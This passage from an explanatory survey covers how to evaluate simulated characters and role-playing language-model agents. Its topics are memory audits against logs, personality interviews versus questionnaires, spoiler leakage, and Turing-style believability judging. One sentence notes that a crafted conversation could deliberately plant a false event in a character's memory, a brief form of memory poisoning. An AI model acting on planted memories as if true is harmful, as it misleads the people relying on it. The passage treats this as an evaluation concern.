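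The types of error have different causes. Tom's odd answer came from retrieval, because the program found his plan to talk politics with Isabella but missed the entry in which he had learned about the party. Rajiv's failure looks similar. In the other two cases, the relevant memory was available, but the language model added plausible gossip for Isabella and, for Yuriko, details from its training text about a famous namesake, the author of *Wealth of Nations*. Better retrieval might well have helped Rajiv and Tom, but it would not have prevented Yuriko's error.

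An auditor who wants to catch embellishment has to split an answer into separate claims. "Sam is running, and he'll make an announcement tomorrow" contains two, and the log supports one of them. This takes longer than coding the whole answer yes or no, but it can show partial support, such as half of an answer's claims.

### The noes that nobody checked

The gap is easiest to see in a table that sets the log against the answer. Suppose an auditor asks a character 100 questions and checks every reply. These numbers are invented:

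| | Character claims to know | Character denies knowing |
|---|---|---|
| Log contains the experience | 45 | 15 |
| Log does not contain it | 5 | 35 |

Precision is the share of the character's claims that the log supports, here 45 / 50, or 90%. Recall, in the statistical sense, is the share of logged experiences that the character reports when asked, here 45 / 60, or 75%. Computing recall requires counting the false denials (top right cell). The Smallville auditors worked only in the left column, so they measured precision alone, and a character who denied almost everything could still get a perfect precision score.

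If 453 was the number of yeses, Smallville's precision for acquaintances was 447 / 453, or 98.7%. Its recall must be between 75% and 100%. It would be 100% if all 147 denials were correct, and 447 / (447 + 147), or 75%, if they were all false.

The range is much wider for the news items. Eight residents said they knew about the candidacy and seventeen didn't, so between 8 and 25 had been told. If Rajiv repeated his interview answer, at least nine had been told.

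The rise from one resident to eight who could report Sam's candidacy therefore reflects both how far the news travelled and how well residents remembered it. Searching all 25 residents' logs for conversations about the candidacy would have counted everyone who had been told, and the interviews would then have shown how many could still report it.

Comparing two characters' chat logs is also an easy way to find some of the false denials. If Klaus has a logged chat with somebody who denies knowing him, that person's log should contain the same chat. The nine or so pairs in which only one character claimed to know the other would be a good place to start.

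Work on memory in chatbots suggests that these denials deserve attention. *HaluMem* (Chen, Niu and colleagues, 2025) tested six memory systems, which are programs that store facts from a user's conversations with an assistant. Each answer was marked as correct, hallucinated or omitted, with "omitted" meaning that the system failed to answer because the memory was missing. All six systems omitted more answers than they hallucinated, on both the shorter and the longer set of conversations. One of them, Mem0, answered 53% of the questions on the shorter set correctly, hallucinated on 19% and omitted 28%. If omissions are left out, its accuracy rises to 73%. These rates don't carry over to Smallville, because the systems were assistants remembering facts about users, and GPT-4o did the marking.

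### Simulations with a built-in answer key

Checking a character's denials by hand is slow, because confirming a no means reading the entire log, whereas one matching entry is enough to support a yes. Researchers have since built simulations that produce the correct answers as they run.

In *MEMARENA*, Zhang and Ma (2026) simulated 50 people for 15 days. Their program records who took part in each conversation and who could see each announcement, and every simulated night it derives questions and answers from that record. Each person's answer key covers only the conversations they took part in and the announcements they could see, so someone who wasn't at a private dinner is right to know nothing about it.

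Some tests also check denials directly by pairing questions that have an answer with questions that rest on an invented premise. Charlie's assistant might be asked when Alice's medical appointment is, which she mentioned, and what it will cost, which she didn't. A system that refuses every question gets full marks on the questions with an invented premise and zero on the answerable ones.

Zhang and Ma also helped to locate the source of errors by testing each model both with ordinary memory systems and with exactly the conversations that contained the evidence. On questions that required reasoning over memories, the largest model, Qwen3-32B, got 45.5% right with the best of the ordinary memory systems and 70.0% with the evidence supplied. So a little under half of its errors came from not finding the right memories, and the rest remained even with the evidence in the prompt. One could run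 the same check on Rajiv by putting his memory of hearing about Sam into the prompt and asking him about the election again.

*MEMARENA* tests assistants that answer questions about their owners' lives, so it doesn't show whether a character can remember and stay in role at the same time. Most of the answers in its answer key follow mechanically from the simulation's records, but a language model wrote the ones for the factual questions.

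A smaller town makes the answer key easier to build. In *AURA*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) limited their town to five residents so that they could work out the correct answer to every question. Fixed rules determine even the residents' moods and whether they are free to talk. On 50 factual questions about the town, a plain language model (GPT-4o mini, from 2024) scored 0.07 out of 1, and the best method, which consulted all eight sources of information before answering, scored 0.766.

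The same study shows that an audit can fail because it is too easy. When the researchers scored whether residents' routine actions fitted the town, the scores for all five versions of the system they compared were within 0.024 of one another. Most of the actions were things like sleeping at home at six in the morning, which any model gets right without a memory.

Residents of that town update their beliefs about one another only when they meet, so their beliefs go out of date. If one of them last saw Lin Wei in the café and she has since gone home, "in the café" is the right answer for that resident even though it is no longer true. An answer key has to specify whether it records a resident's beliefs or the actual state of the town, and for a test of a character's memory it should record the beliefs.

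Built-in answer keys can also be wrong. The language model that writes the simulated conversations may add plausible details that were never in the plan, and a character who remembers such a detail correctly would lose a mark for inventing it. *From Recall to Forgetting* (2026) automatically checks each generated conversation against the planned memories and rejects a whole batch if human annotators find any inconsistency.

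### Auditing a life story

A character has much more room to invent when it tells a story than when it answers a question such as "Do you know of Maria Lopez?" Renze (2026), in *Auditing the Synthetic Memoir*, checked 366 short first-person anecdotes that ChatGPT had written about her life for a page-a-day gift book. A language model compared the main scene of each anecdote with her memoirs, talks and other records, and she settled four critical points herself.

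Only 12 scenes had support in the records. Another 227 were invented but included real people or places, 108 had no connection to the records, and 19 contradicted them. The most common result was the same kind of error Isabella made, repeated throughout a book. For example, Renze did work at the software company Evernote, but most of the scenes set there have no source.

ChatGPT hadn't seen her records. It had only a template, two sample days and a quotation for each entry, so it was closer to a Smallville character without a memory stream than to the full program. Renze therefore generated 60 of the days again with GPT-5.4. Without the records in the prompt, none of the new scenes were supported by them. When the prompt included relevant excerpts and an instruction to use only what they supported, 10 of the 60 scenes were supported. Access to memories clearly helped, but most scenes still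 failed. Smallville's 98.7% should be read with these failures in mind, since it comes from the easiest kind of question.

Renze also tested the classification by having two further language-model raters each mark a sample of 60 days. They agreed with the original verdict on whether a scene had support in 95% and 98% of cases, but high agreement was to be expected because almost no scenes had support. On the four categories, agreement fell to 63% and 82%. Many of the disputes were over whether an entry had an invented scene in a real setting or no connection to the records. For example, one entry had the character working 80-hour weeks at Evernote. The records include the job but not the hours, so either category was reasonable. Anyone who sorts a character's errors into types will need a rule for such cases before starting.

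Renze can conclude less from a missing record than someone checking Klaus's answers can. Many real events never appear in memoirs or talks, so she calls her headline figure a rate of failed verification and reserves "fabricated" for the 19 contradicted scenes. Klaus's log should contain everything he perceived during the two days, so a gap in it is much stronger evidence that he made something up, but only about those two days. John Lin, for example, has known Sam and Jennifer Moore, the old couple next door, for a few years, and his log has barely a sentence about it. If an interviewer asked how they first met, John could make up a story or say he didn't remember, and neither answer would conflict with his log.

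### What a log cannot settle

Some good answers have no entry behind them. Asked what book Ayesha Khan would like, Klaus suggested one of Shakespeare's plays or a work of literary criticism, because of her thesis. No log entry contains that preference, presumably, and the guess is still a sensible one. An auditor can look up the thesis but has to judge the step from thesis to book. (The look-up is worth doing. In that answer Klaus said Ayesha "wrote" the thesis, while elsewhere in the interview she is still working on it.)

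A character's claims about what other people want are even harder to check, because the log records only what those people said. *Mind or Message?* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested such claims by having pairs of agents negotiate over five issues, with each side's priorities fixed in advance and hidden from the other. The agents reached a deal in 96.2% of 160 negotiations, and the transcripts read well. But when asked for their partner's top priority, the agents named it correctly only 51.2% of the time, compared with 20% for random guessing.

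The researchers then showed the finished transcripts to a reader that had its own priorities. Given the same transcript, the reader was right 66.6% of the time when its priorities matched the partner's and 51.6% of the time when they were reversed. So a character who describes a friend's wishes accurately may just be attributing its own wishes to the friend.

The audit counts Rajiv's vague reply about the election as an error, but a busy painter who had heard about a candidate once might well forget the details and give the same reply. Wang, Tomlin and colleagues (2026), in *Simulating Human Memory with Language Models*, gave ten memory tasks to 50 people and nine models. People could repeat about seven digits on average, while every model could repeat twenty. Telling the models to imitate a person with a limited memory made little difference on most tasks, and the errors they did make differed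 from people's. In the digit task, 87% of the models' wrong sequences had the right length, compared with 55% of the people's.

A simulated resident who could recite every remark from the past two weeks would score perfectly when its answers were checked against its memory log, but it would be a poor imitation of a person. Judging whether Rajiv forgets as a person would requires data on people, which the logs don't contain.

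The log itself may also be wrong. In many systems, a language model decides what to store, and Chen and colleagues found that errors made at that stage carried through to the answers. In one of their examples, a user explains that a new fascination with parrots has made them reconsider an earlier dislike, but the system stores that the user dislikes parrots. An answer based on that entry would match the log and still be wrong. In the five systems whose stored memories Chen and colleagues could inspect, accuracy was below 62%. *LLM-based Agents Suffer from Hallucinations* (2025), a survey, reports that agents usually treat whatever is in their memory as reliable and act on it.

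*ID-RAG* warns that such errors can also spread between characters in a town. Suppose Isabella tells Maria about Sam's announcement. Maria's log now contains a real conversation about it, so an auditor who asks her about the announcement will find that conversation and mark her answer as supported. Park and colleagues suggest that someone could do this on purpose, using a carefully built conversation to convince a character of an event that never happened.

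Two characters' logs can support opposite answers. In one of the paper's examples, John tells a reporter that he, Yuriko and Tom have all agreed to vote for Sam. In another, Tom tells Isabella that he doesn't like Sam and finds him out of touch. The examples may come from different runs, but if they came from the same one, an auditor who read only John's log could easily pass his answer. Checking it would mean reading Tom's log too. Checking the announcement would mean reading Sam's log, where the program stores his plans for the next day.

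## How can an interview show whether an agent is true to its role?

A judge can check Klaus Mueller's answers against a log because the program recorded what happened to him. An agent playing Hermione Granger has no log of her life, so a judge has to compare its answers with the seven novels or with readers' ideas of what she is like. Klaus needs the same kind of check when the interviewer asks about his character rather than his week, because only the paragraph his designers wrote defines his character.

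The survey *From Persona to Personalization* (2024) separates the abilities a model brings to any role, such as fluent and engaging conversation, from how well an agent reproduces one particular character. An agent playing Hermione may converse well but portray her poorly. Its portrayal of her personality is harder to test than its knowledge of facts such as her school house, because the Harry Potter books give her house but not a score for conscientiousness.

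### A form to fill in, or a conversation

Psychologists often measure personality with questionnaires. The Big Five Inventory lists short statements, such as "is curious about many different things", and people rate from 1 to 5 how well each one describes them. The ratings produce scores on five traits: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. The quickest way to test an agent is to give it the same form, a method called self-report. The researcher tells the model to act as Hermione, shows it a statement, and asks for only a number.

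An interviewer can ask about the same traits with open questions. One item on openness becomes a question about whether the character likes to ponder the laws of the universe. The agent playing Draco Malfoy replied that he had better things to do than waste his time on trivial matters. The agent playing Kamisato Ayaka, from the video game *Genshin Impact*, said that of course she was interested. A judge can work out a score from answers like these.

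*InCharacter* (Wang, Xiao and colleagues, 2023) tested the same agents with both methods to see which gave results closer to how readers see the characters. The agents ran mainly on GPT-3.5, so the scores are out of date, but the design is still the clearest comparison of the two methods.

They needed characters that several developers had already turned into agents and that many fans had rated. They started from two research collections, kept the characters that also existed on the commercial service Character.AI, and dropped any with fewer than ten fan ratings. Then they picked from each personality type in turn, so that no type would dominate. The final 32 include eight characters from the Harry Potter books, Sheldon Cooper, James Bond, Shrek and one real person, the singer Jim Morrison.

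The reference labels came from fans. People vote on the personality types of fictional characters on a website called the Personality Database. Wang and colleagues labelled a character high on a trait if more than 60% of voters put it on the high side, and low if fewer than 40% did. They left out anything in between as too ambiguous. The site covers two of the study's 14 scales, the Big Five and the 16 Personalities test, a popular relative of the Myers-Briggs types. For the others, which range from narcissism to love of money to interest in 41 kinds of work, the researchers recruited people who knew the characters, mostly from Fudan University, and collected two or three sets of ratings per character.

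Agreement among these annotators, corrected for chance, averaged 0.61 on a scale where 1 is perfect. It reached 0.77 on the 16 Personalities but only 0.46 on the work interests, probably because novels and films seldom reveal what kinds of work a character would like. The annotators' labels also aren't independent of the fan site's, because Wang and colleagues had screened the annotators against the site and replaced anyone who differed from it on more than two traits.

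After each interview, a language model scored the answers in one of three ways. It could fill in the form for the character, deciding how much the character agreed with each statement. It could choose among options that described the trait itself. Or it could read a description of the trait and a batch of related answers, then give one overall rating. The table shows the results with GPT-4 as the judge.

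| Method | Big Five traits on the correct side | Characters with every Big Five trait correct | 16 Personalities traits on the correct side |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-report | 63.3% | 7.3% | 65.6% |
| Self-report, reasoning before each choice | 67.1% | 9.4% | 66.9% |
| Interview, judge fills in the form | 64.3% | 6.2% | 75.5% |
| Interview, judge picks a trait description | 72.2% | 14.6% | 80.2% |
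| Interview, judge rates the trait from a batch of answers | 76.6% | 31.2% | 80.7% |

Tossing a coin would score about 50% in the first and last columns.

The best interview method beat self-report by 13 points on the Big Five, but it changed both how the agent answered and how the answers were scored. When the judge only filled in the form from the agent's open answers, the interview scored 64.3%, one point above self-report, so most of the gain came from better scoring. On the 16 Personalities, the open answers alone added ten points. Form-filling also matched human judgment less often than trait ratings did. In a check of 100 cases, GPT-4's form choices differed from a human's by less than one point in 57, compared with 82 for its trait ratings. The agents' answers may therefore have contained more information than form-filling captured.

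The average also hides large differences between traits. In a run with GPT-3.5 as the judge, the published percentages correspond to 30 of 32 characters on the correct side for agreeableness, but only 19 of 32 for extraversion and 17 of 30 for neuroticism, results that random guessing would often match.

The size of the interview's lead over self-report also depends on the labels, though the interview scored higher with both sets. Against the recruited annotators' labels, the interview scored 67.5% on the Big Five and self-report 60.1%, which cuts the lead to about seven points. Wang and colleagues trust the fan site's labels more because far more people contributed to them.

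The printed rating prompt has a slot for the participant's name. If that slot contained "Hermione Granger", the judge could have rated her as conscientious based on its training data, regardless of how the agent answered. Whether the judge was given the name needs checking before anyone repeats the study.

### Why the form and the conversation disagree

An agent that is asked only for a number has little chance to show its role. Wang and colleagues argue that its choice then easily reflects the underlying model's training data, and the spread of scores across the 32 agents supports this. Big Five scores had a standard deviation of 1.03 in the interviews but only 0.71 on the questionnaire, where characters such as Draco and Shrek looked more alike.

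Some agents refused to fill in the form, apparently because they were playing uncooperative characters. Wang and colleagues recorded these refusals as neutral answers. Refusing may be the most faithful response for such a character, but scoring it as neutral moves the agent's result towards the middle of every trait. An interviewer can use a refusal or a rude answer as evidence of the character's personality.

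Interviews have a weakness too, because many of the questions invite a yes. Asked whether he was prone to worrying that things would get worse, the Character.AI version of Zhong Li, a composed guardian figure in *Genshin Impact*, said that he often worried and dwelt on the worst cases. Another agent playing him replied that worry is human but solves nothing, which is much more in character. Overall, the Character.AI agents agreed with 66% of the Big Five questions and disagreed with 17%, and their personality match was 52%, about the same as a coin toss.

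The Big Five Inventory partly protects against this habit because some of its items are reverse-scored. For example, agreeing that one prefers routine work lowers the openness score. An agent that says yes to everything therefore contradicts itself and scores near the middle, and a judge who reads all its answers on a trait together can notice the pattern.

Later studies have mostly used interviews too. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Crafting Customisable Characters with LLMs*, avoided self-report scales because, as Wang and colleagues had argued, the answers may conflict with the personality an agent shows. *Dynamic Context Adaptation for Consistent Role-Playing Agents with Retrieval-Augmented Generations* (2025) also scores personality from interview answers. *PsyPlay* (2025) instead evaluates the personality an agent shows in dialogue on a set topic, where nothing in the conversation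 resembles a test item.

### Five things to listen for

Personality is only part of a role. In *Character-LLM*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2023) trained a separate copy of a small model for each of nine characters, including Cleopatra and Lord Voldemort, on about 1,600 reconstructed scenes per character. They then interviewed the models with 857 single questions, with no memory carried over between questions, and with longer conversations in which ChatGPT played a curious visitor who pressed the character whenever it dodged a question. GPT-3.5 scored the answers from 1 to 7 on five dimensions.

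| Dimension | What the judge looks for | Question | Passing answer | Failing answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorisation | Correct, specific facts about the character's life | Beethoven, what were your parents like? | His father was harsh and beat him for mistakes | His father always encouraged his musical dreams |
| Values | The character's own aims and convictions | Voldemort, what should happen to a follower who spares an enemy out of pity? | Punishment, because pity is weakness | Praise, because mercy takes courage |
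| Personality | The character's way of thinking, speaking and reacting | Zhong Li, do you tend to worry? | Worry solves nothing, so one should think calmly | He often worries about the worst case |
| Hallucination | No knowledge the character could not have | Beethoven, how do you write a sorting program in Python? | He doesn't understand and asks for an explanation | He explains how to write it |
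| Stability | The same character late in a long conversation | Beethoven, thirty questions later, what was your father like? | Still the harsh teacher | He thanks the visitor for a thoughtful question and offers further help |

(The values and stability rows are invented examples. The others paraphrase answers that Shao and colleagues or Wang and colleagues printed.)

Shao and colleagues use *character hallucination* to mean that an agent shows knowledge its character should lack. Unlike a hallucinated memory, this knowledge may be correct. Beethoven's sorting program might work perfectly, but Beethoven shouldn't be able to write one. They reduced the problem with fewer than 100 training scenes per character in which somebody tries to provoke such knowledge. An agent can also partly fail. ChatGPT's Beethoven denied knowing Python but then discussed how to arrange the elements in a sorting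 algorithm.

The memorisation test is only as reliable as the judge's knowledge of the facts. Shao and colleagues praised their trained Beethoven's answer about his parents as closer to how a real person would reply. In the same answer, he says his mother supported him during his early years in Vienna by working as a seamstress, but she died in Bonn in 1787, five years before he settled in Vienna. The answer is right about his harsh father but adds a vivid invention, much as Isabella did with Sam Moore's announcement.

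The trained agents beat two other models of the same size on every dimension except values and came close to the much larger ChatGPT. Shao and colleagues suspect that the agents scored low on values because their replies were shorter and more natural. If so, the judge favored longer replies and would mark down an agent for accurately playing a taciturn character.

The five dimensions have stayed in use longer than the models. *PsyAgent* (2026) still uses them as a test panel, and Yang and colleagues applied them to written personas. They created 68 invented people, such as Zephyr Orion, a jovial astronaut who paints and has a younger sister called Luna. For each person, GPT-4 expanded a few chosen traits into a profile and wrote 50 interview questions. Both GPT-4 and human raters then scored ten systems. An invented person has no facts beyond the profile, so a judge can check Luna's name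 but has to guess how Zephyr would take bad news.

The human scores may not measure five separate dimensions. GPT-3.5 received 5.49, 5.50, 5.52, 5.50 and 5.53, and each of the other four general-purpose models had a gap of at most 0.07 between its best and worst dimensions. A model is unlikely to be equally good at remembering a sister's name and holding a conviction, so the raters probably formed one impression of each agent and scored every dimension accordingly. GPT-4's ratings of GPT-3.5 ranged from 5.36 to 6.32, so it did distinguish the dimensions, though not necessarily correctly.

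### Not knowing the ending

One of the models that Shao and colleagues used for comparison was playing Julius Caesar when it was asked where he came from. It described his conquests, his reforms and his own assassination, which it called a cautionary tale. The facts are right, but a living Caesar could not know about his assassination, and a judge who compares the answer with an encyclopedia entry will miss this mistake.

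*TimeChara* (Ahn, Lee and colleagues, 2024) tests this by interviewing 14 characters from four series of novels, including *Harry Potter* and *The Lord of the Rings*, with each interview set at a particular moment in the story. A language model extracted scenes from the books, summarised each event in a sentence and listed who was there. Combining these summaries with question templates produced 10,895 test items.

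After picking a character and a moment, the researchers choose a kind of question. Some questions are about the character's future. First-year Harry should be baffled if asked who his wife is, because he hasn't married yet. Others are about whether the character witnessed an event. If asked whether they saw Harry receive the Invisibility Cloak at Christmas, first-year Ron should say yes and first-year Hermione should say no, because she wasn't there. Other questions test general knowledge of past events or contain a false premise, such as asking Harry how he came to be in Slytherin.

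These tests check a character's answers against the book, much as a log audit checks an agent's answers against its log. Klaus did not appear in his model's training text, but a model playing Harry has been trained on the whole series and has to avoid using knowledge from the later volumes. Training knowledge also caused a minor error in Smallville, when Yuriko Yamamoto said that her neighbour Adam Smith had written *Wealth of Nations*, which is by the 18th-century economist of the same name.

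Ahn and colleagues found that leading models of the time, including GPT-4o, failed often. To help the model that judges the answers, they gave each item a label stating what the character can know at that moment. The judge marks each answer 0 or 1 against this label. On 300 answers that people had also marked, judges with the labels agreed with the human verdicts much more closely than judges without them.

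One remedy is to date the character's memories. *DREAM* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2026) turns a novel into a graph of events, each with a time stamp and links to its causes. For each scene, the program finds the most similar events, takes the latest of their time stamps as the present, and retrieves no events after it.

The test of the time-stamped memory used 20 books from a readers' list of the best books ever, with 30 scenarios for each. GPT-4o compared pairs of dialogues and chose the one that leaked less about later events. When GPT-4o also played the characters, the time-stamped memory won 95% of comparisons against ordinary retrieval of similar passages and 82% against a fixed profile of the character. With Llama 3.1, a small open model, playing the characters, its win rate against the fixed profile fell to 62%.

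A win rate shows which system leaked less, not how much either leaked. The cut-off also depends on the search, so if one of the similar events comes from the last chapter, the present moves there too. The filter applies only to the program's memory, so it can't remove what the model learned in training, and books from a list of favourites are the ones a model is most likely to have learned.

Removing the time stamps lowered GPT-4o's score from 62.9 to 58.2 out of 100 on a general role-playing test that doesn't measure leaks. Xiao and colleagues attribute the drop to the models' need for explicit limits on time, which is plausible. Running the leakage test without time stamps would test this explanation directly.

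Besides knowing the right facts at the right time, an agent has to change as its character does. Song, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *ARCANE*, ask the same question at several points in a story and expect different answers. In one example, a former bully gets in touch with Harry Potter after ten years and asks for help. Early in the series he should refuse, in the middle he should hesitate, and late in the series he should agree. No fact from the books answers the question, so an agent that avoids every spoiler can still get it wrong.

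The benchmark covers 19 novels and 87 characters. A language model traced 570 arcs, each following one way a character changes, such as Harry's move from punishment towards forgiveness. From these it drafted 4,854 test questions, each with a reference answer for every phase of the arc. Some questions are set in a scene from the book, some in a new scene in the same world, and some in a different era. Three annotators reviewed the 223 arcs for the five novels in the main evaluation, and 205 were approved by at least two of them.

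Song and colleagues gave six models six kinds of background and had a language model score their answers from 1 to 100 against reference answers. Every model scored highest when given the character's arc up to the current chapter. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a 2026 model and the strongest of the four they had not trained themselves, scored 62.4 with the arc, 57.7 with its next-best background, and 52.4 with only the character's name and the chapter. The arc beat the best alternative by 0.5 points on scenes from the book, where passages from the text contain the answer, and by 7.7 points on scenes set in another era.

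Part of that lead may be circular, since the same process produced both the arcs given to the models and the reference answers used by the judge. A model that reads "phase two, beginning to forgive" already has roughly the reference answer. Song and colleagues' own controls support this concern. For two of the three models they tested, the arc's name and a label for the current phase, about a fortieth of the text, worked almost as well as the full description. They concede that the reference is one defensible reading of a character among several and that only readers can check it. The low scores without the arc are more useful to an evaluator, because they suggest that a current model given a name and a chapter number plays an averaged version of the character.

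### Taking the name away

All these tests are complicated by the fact that the model has usually learned about the character in training. In *InCharacter*, agents built from a description alone and agents built from past scenes and dialogue alone each matched 71.3% of Big Five traits, while agents with both matched 72.0%. Wang and colleagues conclude that agents can pick up a personality from a character's experiences, even unrelated ones. But we would also expect these results if the model relied largely on what it already associated with the character's name, and one of their prompts told the model to act like Hermione and to know everything she knows.

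Peng and Chen (2026), in *Rethinking Role-Playing Evaluation*, tested role-playing models by replacing the character's name in the prompt with a placeholder, so the model had to play the part from the description alone. They put the real name back into the answers before scoring, so the judge saw no difference in form. They used three models from 2024 and early 2025 and two existing benchmarks.

CharacterEval has 77 characters and a scoring model trained to mark answers from 1 to 5. Without the character's name, GPT-4o's average for staying in character fell from 2.88 to 2.79. Its largest drop, from 2.84 to 2.61, was in behaviour that fits the persona. Gemini 2.0 Flash slipped from 3.25 to 3.23, which could be chance, and the largest Llama 3.1 model's score didn't fall. On the other benchmark, a language model compared pairs of answers and more often chose the one written with the name.

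Peng and Chen conclude that earlier results may have benefited from memorised characters. Their CharacterEval scores clearly support this for only one of three models, but they hid only the name of the character being played. A typical description would still present an unnamed boy whose friends include Ron and Hermione, and any model that knows the books can identify him as Harry Potter. The drop in scores when the name is hidden therefore measures only what the name adds to an already recognisable description, and the full reliance on prior knowledge could be much larger. Asking the model to guess whom it is playing would show how often it recognised the character without the name.

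Obscure books are a stricter test than leaving out a character's name. Song and colleagues tried their method on two little-read Victorian novels, *He Knew He Was Right* and *The Odd Women*. The arc beat the best alternative by 3.8 to 12.5 points on these novels, compared with 2.2 to 8.4 on the five better-known books. This fits the idea that a model relies more on the prompt when it has learned less of the story in training. Klaus Mueller is an even stricter test because he had not appeared in any book.

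Peng and Chen then tried to make up for the missing name by adding a personality type to the prompt. They took the type from self-report, an interview or the fan site, and compared the three on the characters the site covers. GPT-4o's score for staying in character rose from 2.80 to 2.98 with the self-reported type, 2.96 with the interview type and 2.88 with the fan-site type. The other two models' scores barely changed.

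This order is wrong by the standards of *InCharacter*, which treated fans' votes as the truth and found self-report the least accurate method. Perhaps the label's accuracy matters little, and any explicit type makes GPT-4o play the part more boldly, which the scoring model then scores higher. Giving the nameless character a deliberately wrong type would test that. Song and colleagues ran a similar control by giving some agents another character's arc. For the two models that had gained most from the correct arc, the wrong arc did no better than none.

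## Who should judge a character, and should they rate or rank?

A judge can check an agent playing Hermione Granger against the novels, but has no book or log to measure Klaus Mueller's believability against. His score depends on who judges him, how much of his behavior they see, and whether they rate or rank him. Researchers studying computer game characters debated these choices years before generative agents existed, and made some mistakes that evaluators can now avoid.

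### Playing against the character or watching it

The BotPrize was a contest for bots, programs that tried to pass for human players in a shooting game. In 2010 the organisers made judging part of the game by giving every player a gun for tagging opponents as human or bot. A correct tag killed the opponent, and a wrong one killed the judge. Judges didn't have to stop playing to fill in a questionnaire, and they could decide when they had seen enough.

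Some players concentrated on unmasking bots and others on shooting. One person was judged less human than every bot, which Togelius and colleagues attribute to his strategy for doing well at the judging. Some judges complained that the contest was neither a real game nor a proper experiment.

Togelius and colleagues argue that judges who play alter the behaviour they are judging and use up attention and memory they need for judging. They prefer observers, and used them at the 2010 Asia Games Show to judge recordings of *Super Mario Bros*. Sixty visitors watched clips of 20 to 30 seconds, each showing either a person or one of five bots playing a short level. After each clip they voted on whether a human or a computer was in control.

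| Player in the clip | "Human" | "Computer" | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 22 | 32 | 6 |
| REALM, a bot with evolved rules | 17 | 30 | 13 |
| Erek Speed's bot, also evolved | 9 | 41 | 10 |
| Robin Baumgarten's bot, which plans its route | 6 | 46 | 8 |
| Bot that runs and jumps at obstacles | 6 | 48 | 6 |
| Bot that runs and jumps all the time | 0 | 54 | 6 |

The order is sensible, and no observer thought the bot that never stopped jumping was human. But more observers judged the one human player to be a computer than a human, and his five-vote lead over the best bot could be due to chance. He was a skilled player who didn't stop to explore, which may have made him look like a program. Because the test included only one person, we can't tell whether observers misjudge people in general or only misjudged him.

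Togelius and colleagues took the result as support for using observers. The result shows that observers can tell good bots from bad ones, but not that they do it better than players would, because nobody judged these bots by playing with them.

### Talking to the character

Klaus, unlike Mario, can answer questions, so a judge who talks with him can follow up on a suspicious reply. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (Jones and Bergen, 2025), each judge chatted for five minutes with a person and a language model at the same time, then picked which one was human. Judges picked GPT-4.5 73% of the time when its prompt told it to play an introverted young person who knew internet slang. Without the character, they picked it 36% of the time, according to UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*. They picked ELIZA, a rule-based chatbot from the 1960s, 23% of the time.

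Judges were still often fooled when they had more time. *Modern AI is often judged to be more human than actual humans* (Dolan, 2026) describes a replication with 205 new participants and 15-minute conversations. Judges picked GPT-5 as the human 59% of the time and ELIZA 17%.

The meaning of a percentage like this depends on the experiment's design. In an earlier experiment, reported in *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2024), each judge talked to only one partner. Judges took GPT-4 for a human 54% of the time, which was 13 points below the 67% for real people, a more useful baseline here than 50%. When judges choose between two partners, every vote for the model is a vote against a person, so the percentage already compares the two.

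People who only read a transcript may judge about as well as those who ask the questions. In *Judging the Judges* (2025), Rathi, Bergen and Jones collected 616 conversations in which students questioned a person or a program, then had 50 other people from the same population read the transcripts. The questioners were right 64% of the time and the readers 60%, a difference that was not statistically significant. An earlier experiment had found a gap of 16 points, but its readers and questioners came from different populations, which may explain the gap.

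Readers did about as well as questioners on real people (73% against 71%) but worse on programs (53% against 60%). Questioners could see how long each reply took, which a transcript doesn't show. Readers depended on questions someone else had chosen, so a study of Klaus that uses readers still needs a competent interviewer.

Recent studies differ on how well people spot a machine. *Cultural Competence in Context* (2026) tested whether a model could pass as human in Finnish, which the researchers had expected to be harder. In 36 conversations, 47% of final verdicts were right, 44% were wrong and the rest were undecided. *Book your room in the Turing Hotel!* (2026) found people 72% accurate in mixed group chats. The two studies used different languages and formats, and either difference could explain the gap. In *The Collective Turing Test* (2025), people tried to identify human group discussions,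 and the length of the discussion had no significant effect.

All these judges were deciding whether a person was typing, which is the wrong question for Klaus. Dolan reports that judges tended to guess "human" when a partner made small typing errors or didn't know something, so a program that played a careful student well could lose votes for spelling correctly. An evaluator can still borrow the rest of the design by hiding which answers come from the program, including a real person, and adding a deliberately weak system such as ELIZA to check that the judges are paying attention.

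### Rating, ranking and marking each moment

Suppose three judges score two versions of Klaus from 1 to 7. One gives them 7 and 6, another 5 and 4, and the third 3 and 2. The averages are 5 and 4, and the scores overlap so much that the versions look hard to tell apart, even though all three judges prefer the first.

A ranking would show this at once, because it removes the difference between generous and strict judges. For this reason, Togelius and colleagues favour comparisons and yes-or-no questions over rating scales. But a ranking doesn't show that the last judge found both versions poor or, as with the Smallville rankings, how far apart the versions are.

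Ratings can also show the agreement if every judge scores both versions. The analyst subtracts one score from the other for each judge, and here the difference is always 1. Ratings are most misleading when different people rate different versions, because a strict group can make a good character look bad. Ranking still has the advantage of making judges choose between versions they would rate equally.

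Ties are common when the questions are too easy. Al Owayyed, Denga and Brinkman (*Controlled Yet Natural*, 2025) studied a simulated nine-year-old who is bullied at school and is used to train counsellors for a Dutch child helpline. Four coders rated replies from a human-written script and from a language model on five statements, such as "This response makes sense." On a scale of 1 to 7, the model's replies averaged 6.30 and the script's 6.28.

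Two of the four coders had a median rating of 7, so even an excellent reply could hardly have scored higher. This ceiling effect, in which scores are too close to the top of the scale to tell systems apart, is a particular problem here because Al Owayyed and colleagues wanted to show that the model's replies were no worse than the script. Two sets of replies that both reach the ceiling will look equal even if one is better. In a second study, 37 people played the counsellor with both the old rule-based child and the version that included a language model, and found the version with the language model more believable. Talking to both let them notice differences that had not shown up when single replies were rated for whether they made sense.

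Judges also give a rating or ranking after the event, and that one answer has to cover everything they saw. In *Discrete versus Ordinal Time-Continuous Believability Assessment*, Pacheco, Melhart and colleagues had people mark believability moment by moment. Participants played one-minute rounds of a shooting game in which a computer-controlled opponent chased them through a maze. They then watched a replay of their own round and marked how believable the opponent was, so each person was first a participant and then an observer. The instructions defined believable behaviour as playing "like a human would in the given situation."

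Each participant met two opponents that differed in how "frustrated" the program made them. A frustrated opponent saw less, heard more and moved more erratically. Some participants marked each moment as believable or not, while others moved a line up or down, with no maximum or minimum. At the end, everyone said which opponent had been more believable.

Pacheco and colleagues counted the three-second stretches in which each opponent's marks were above the replay's average. With yes-or-no marking, the opponent with more of these stretches was usually the one people chose at the end (a correlation of 0.74). With the moving line, the correlation was −0.11.

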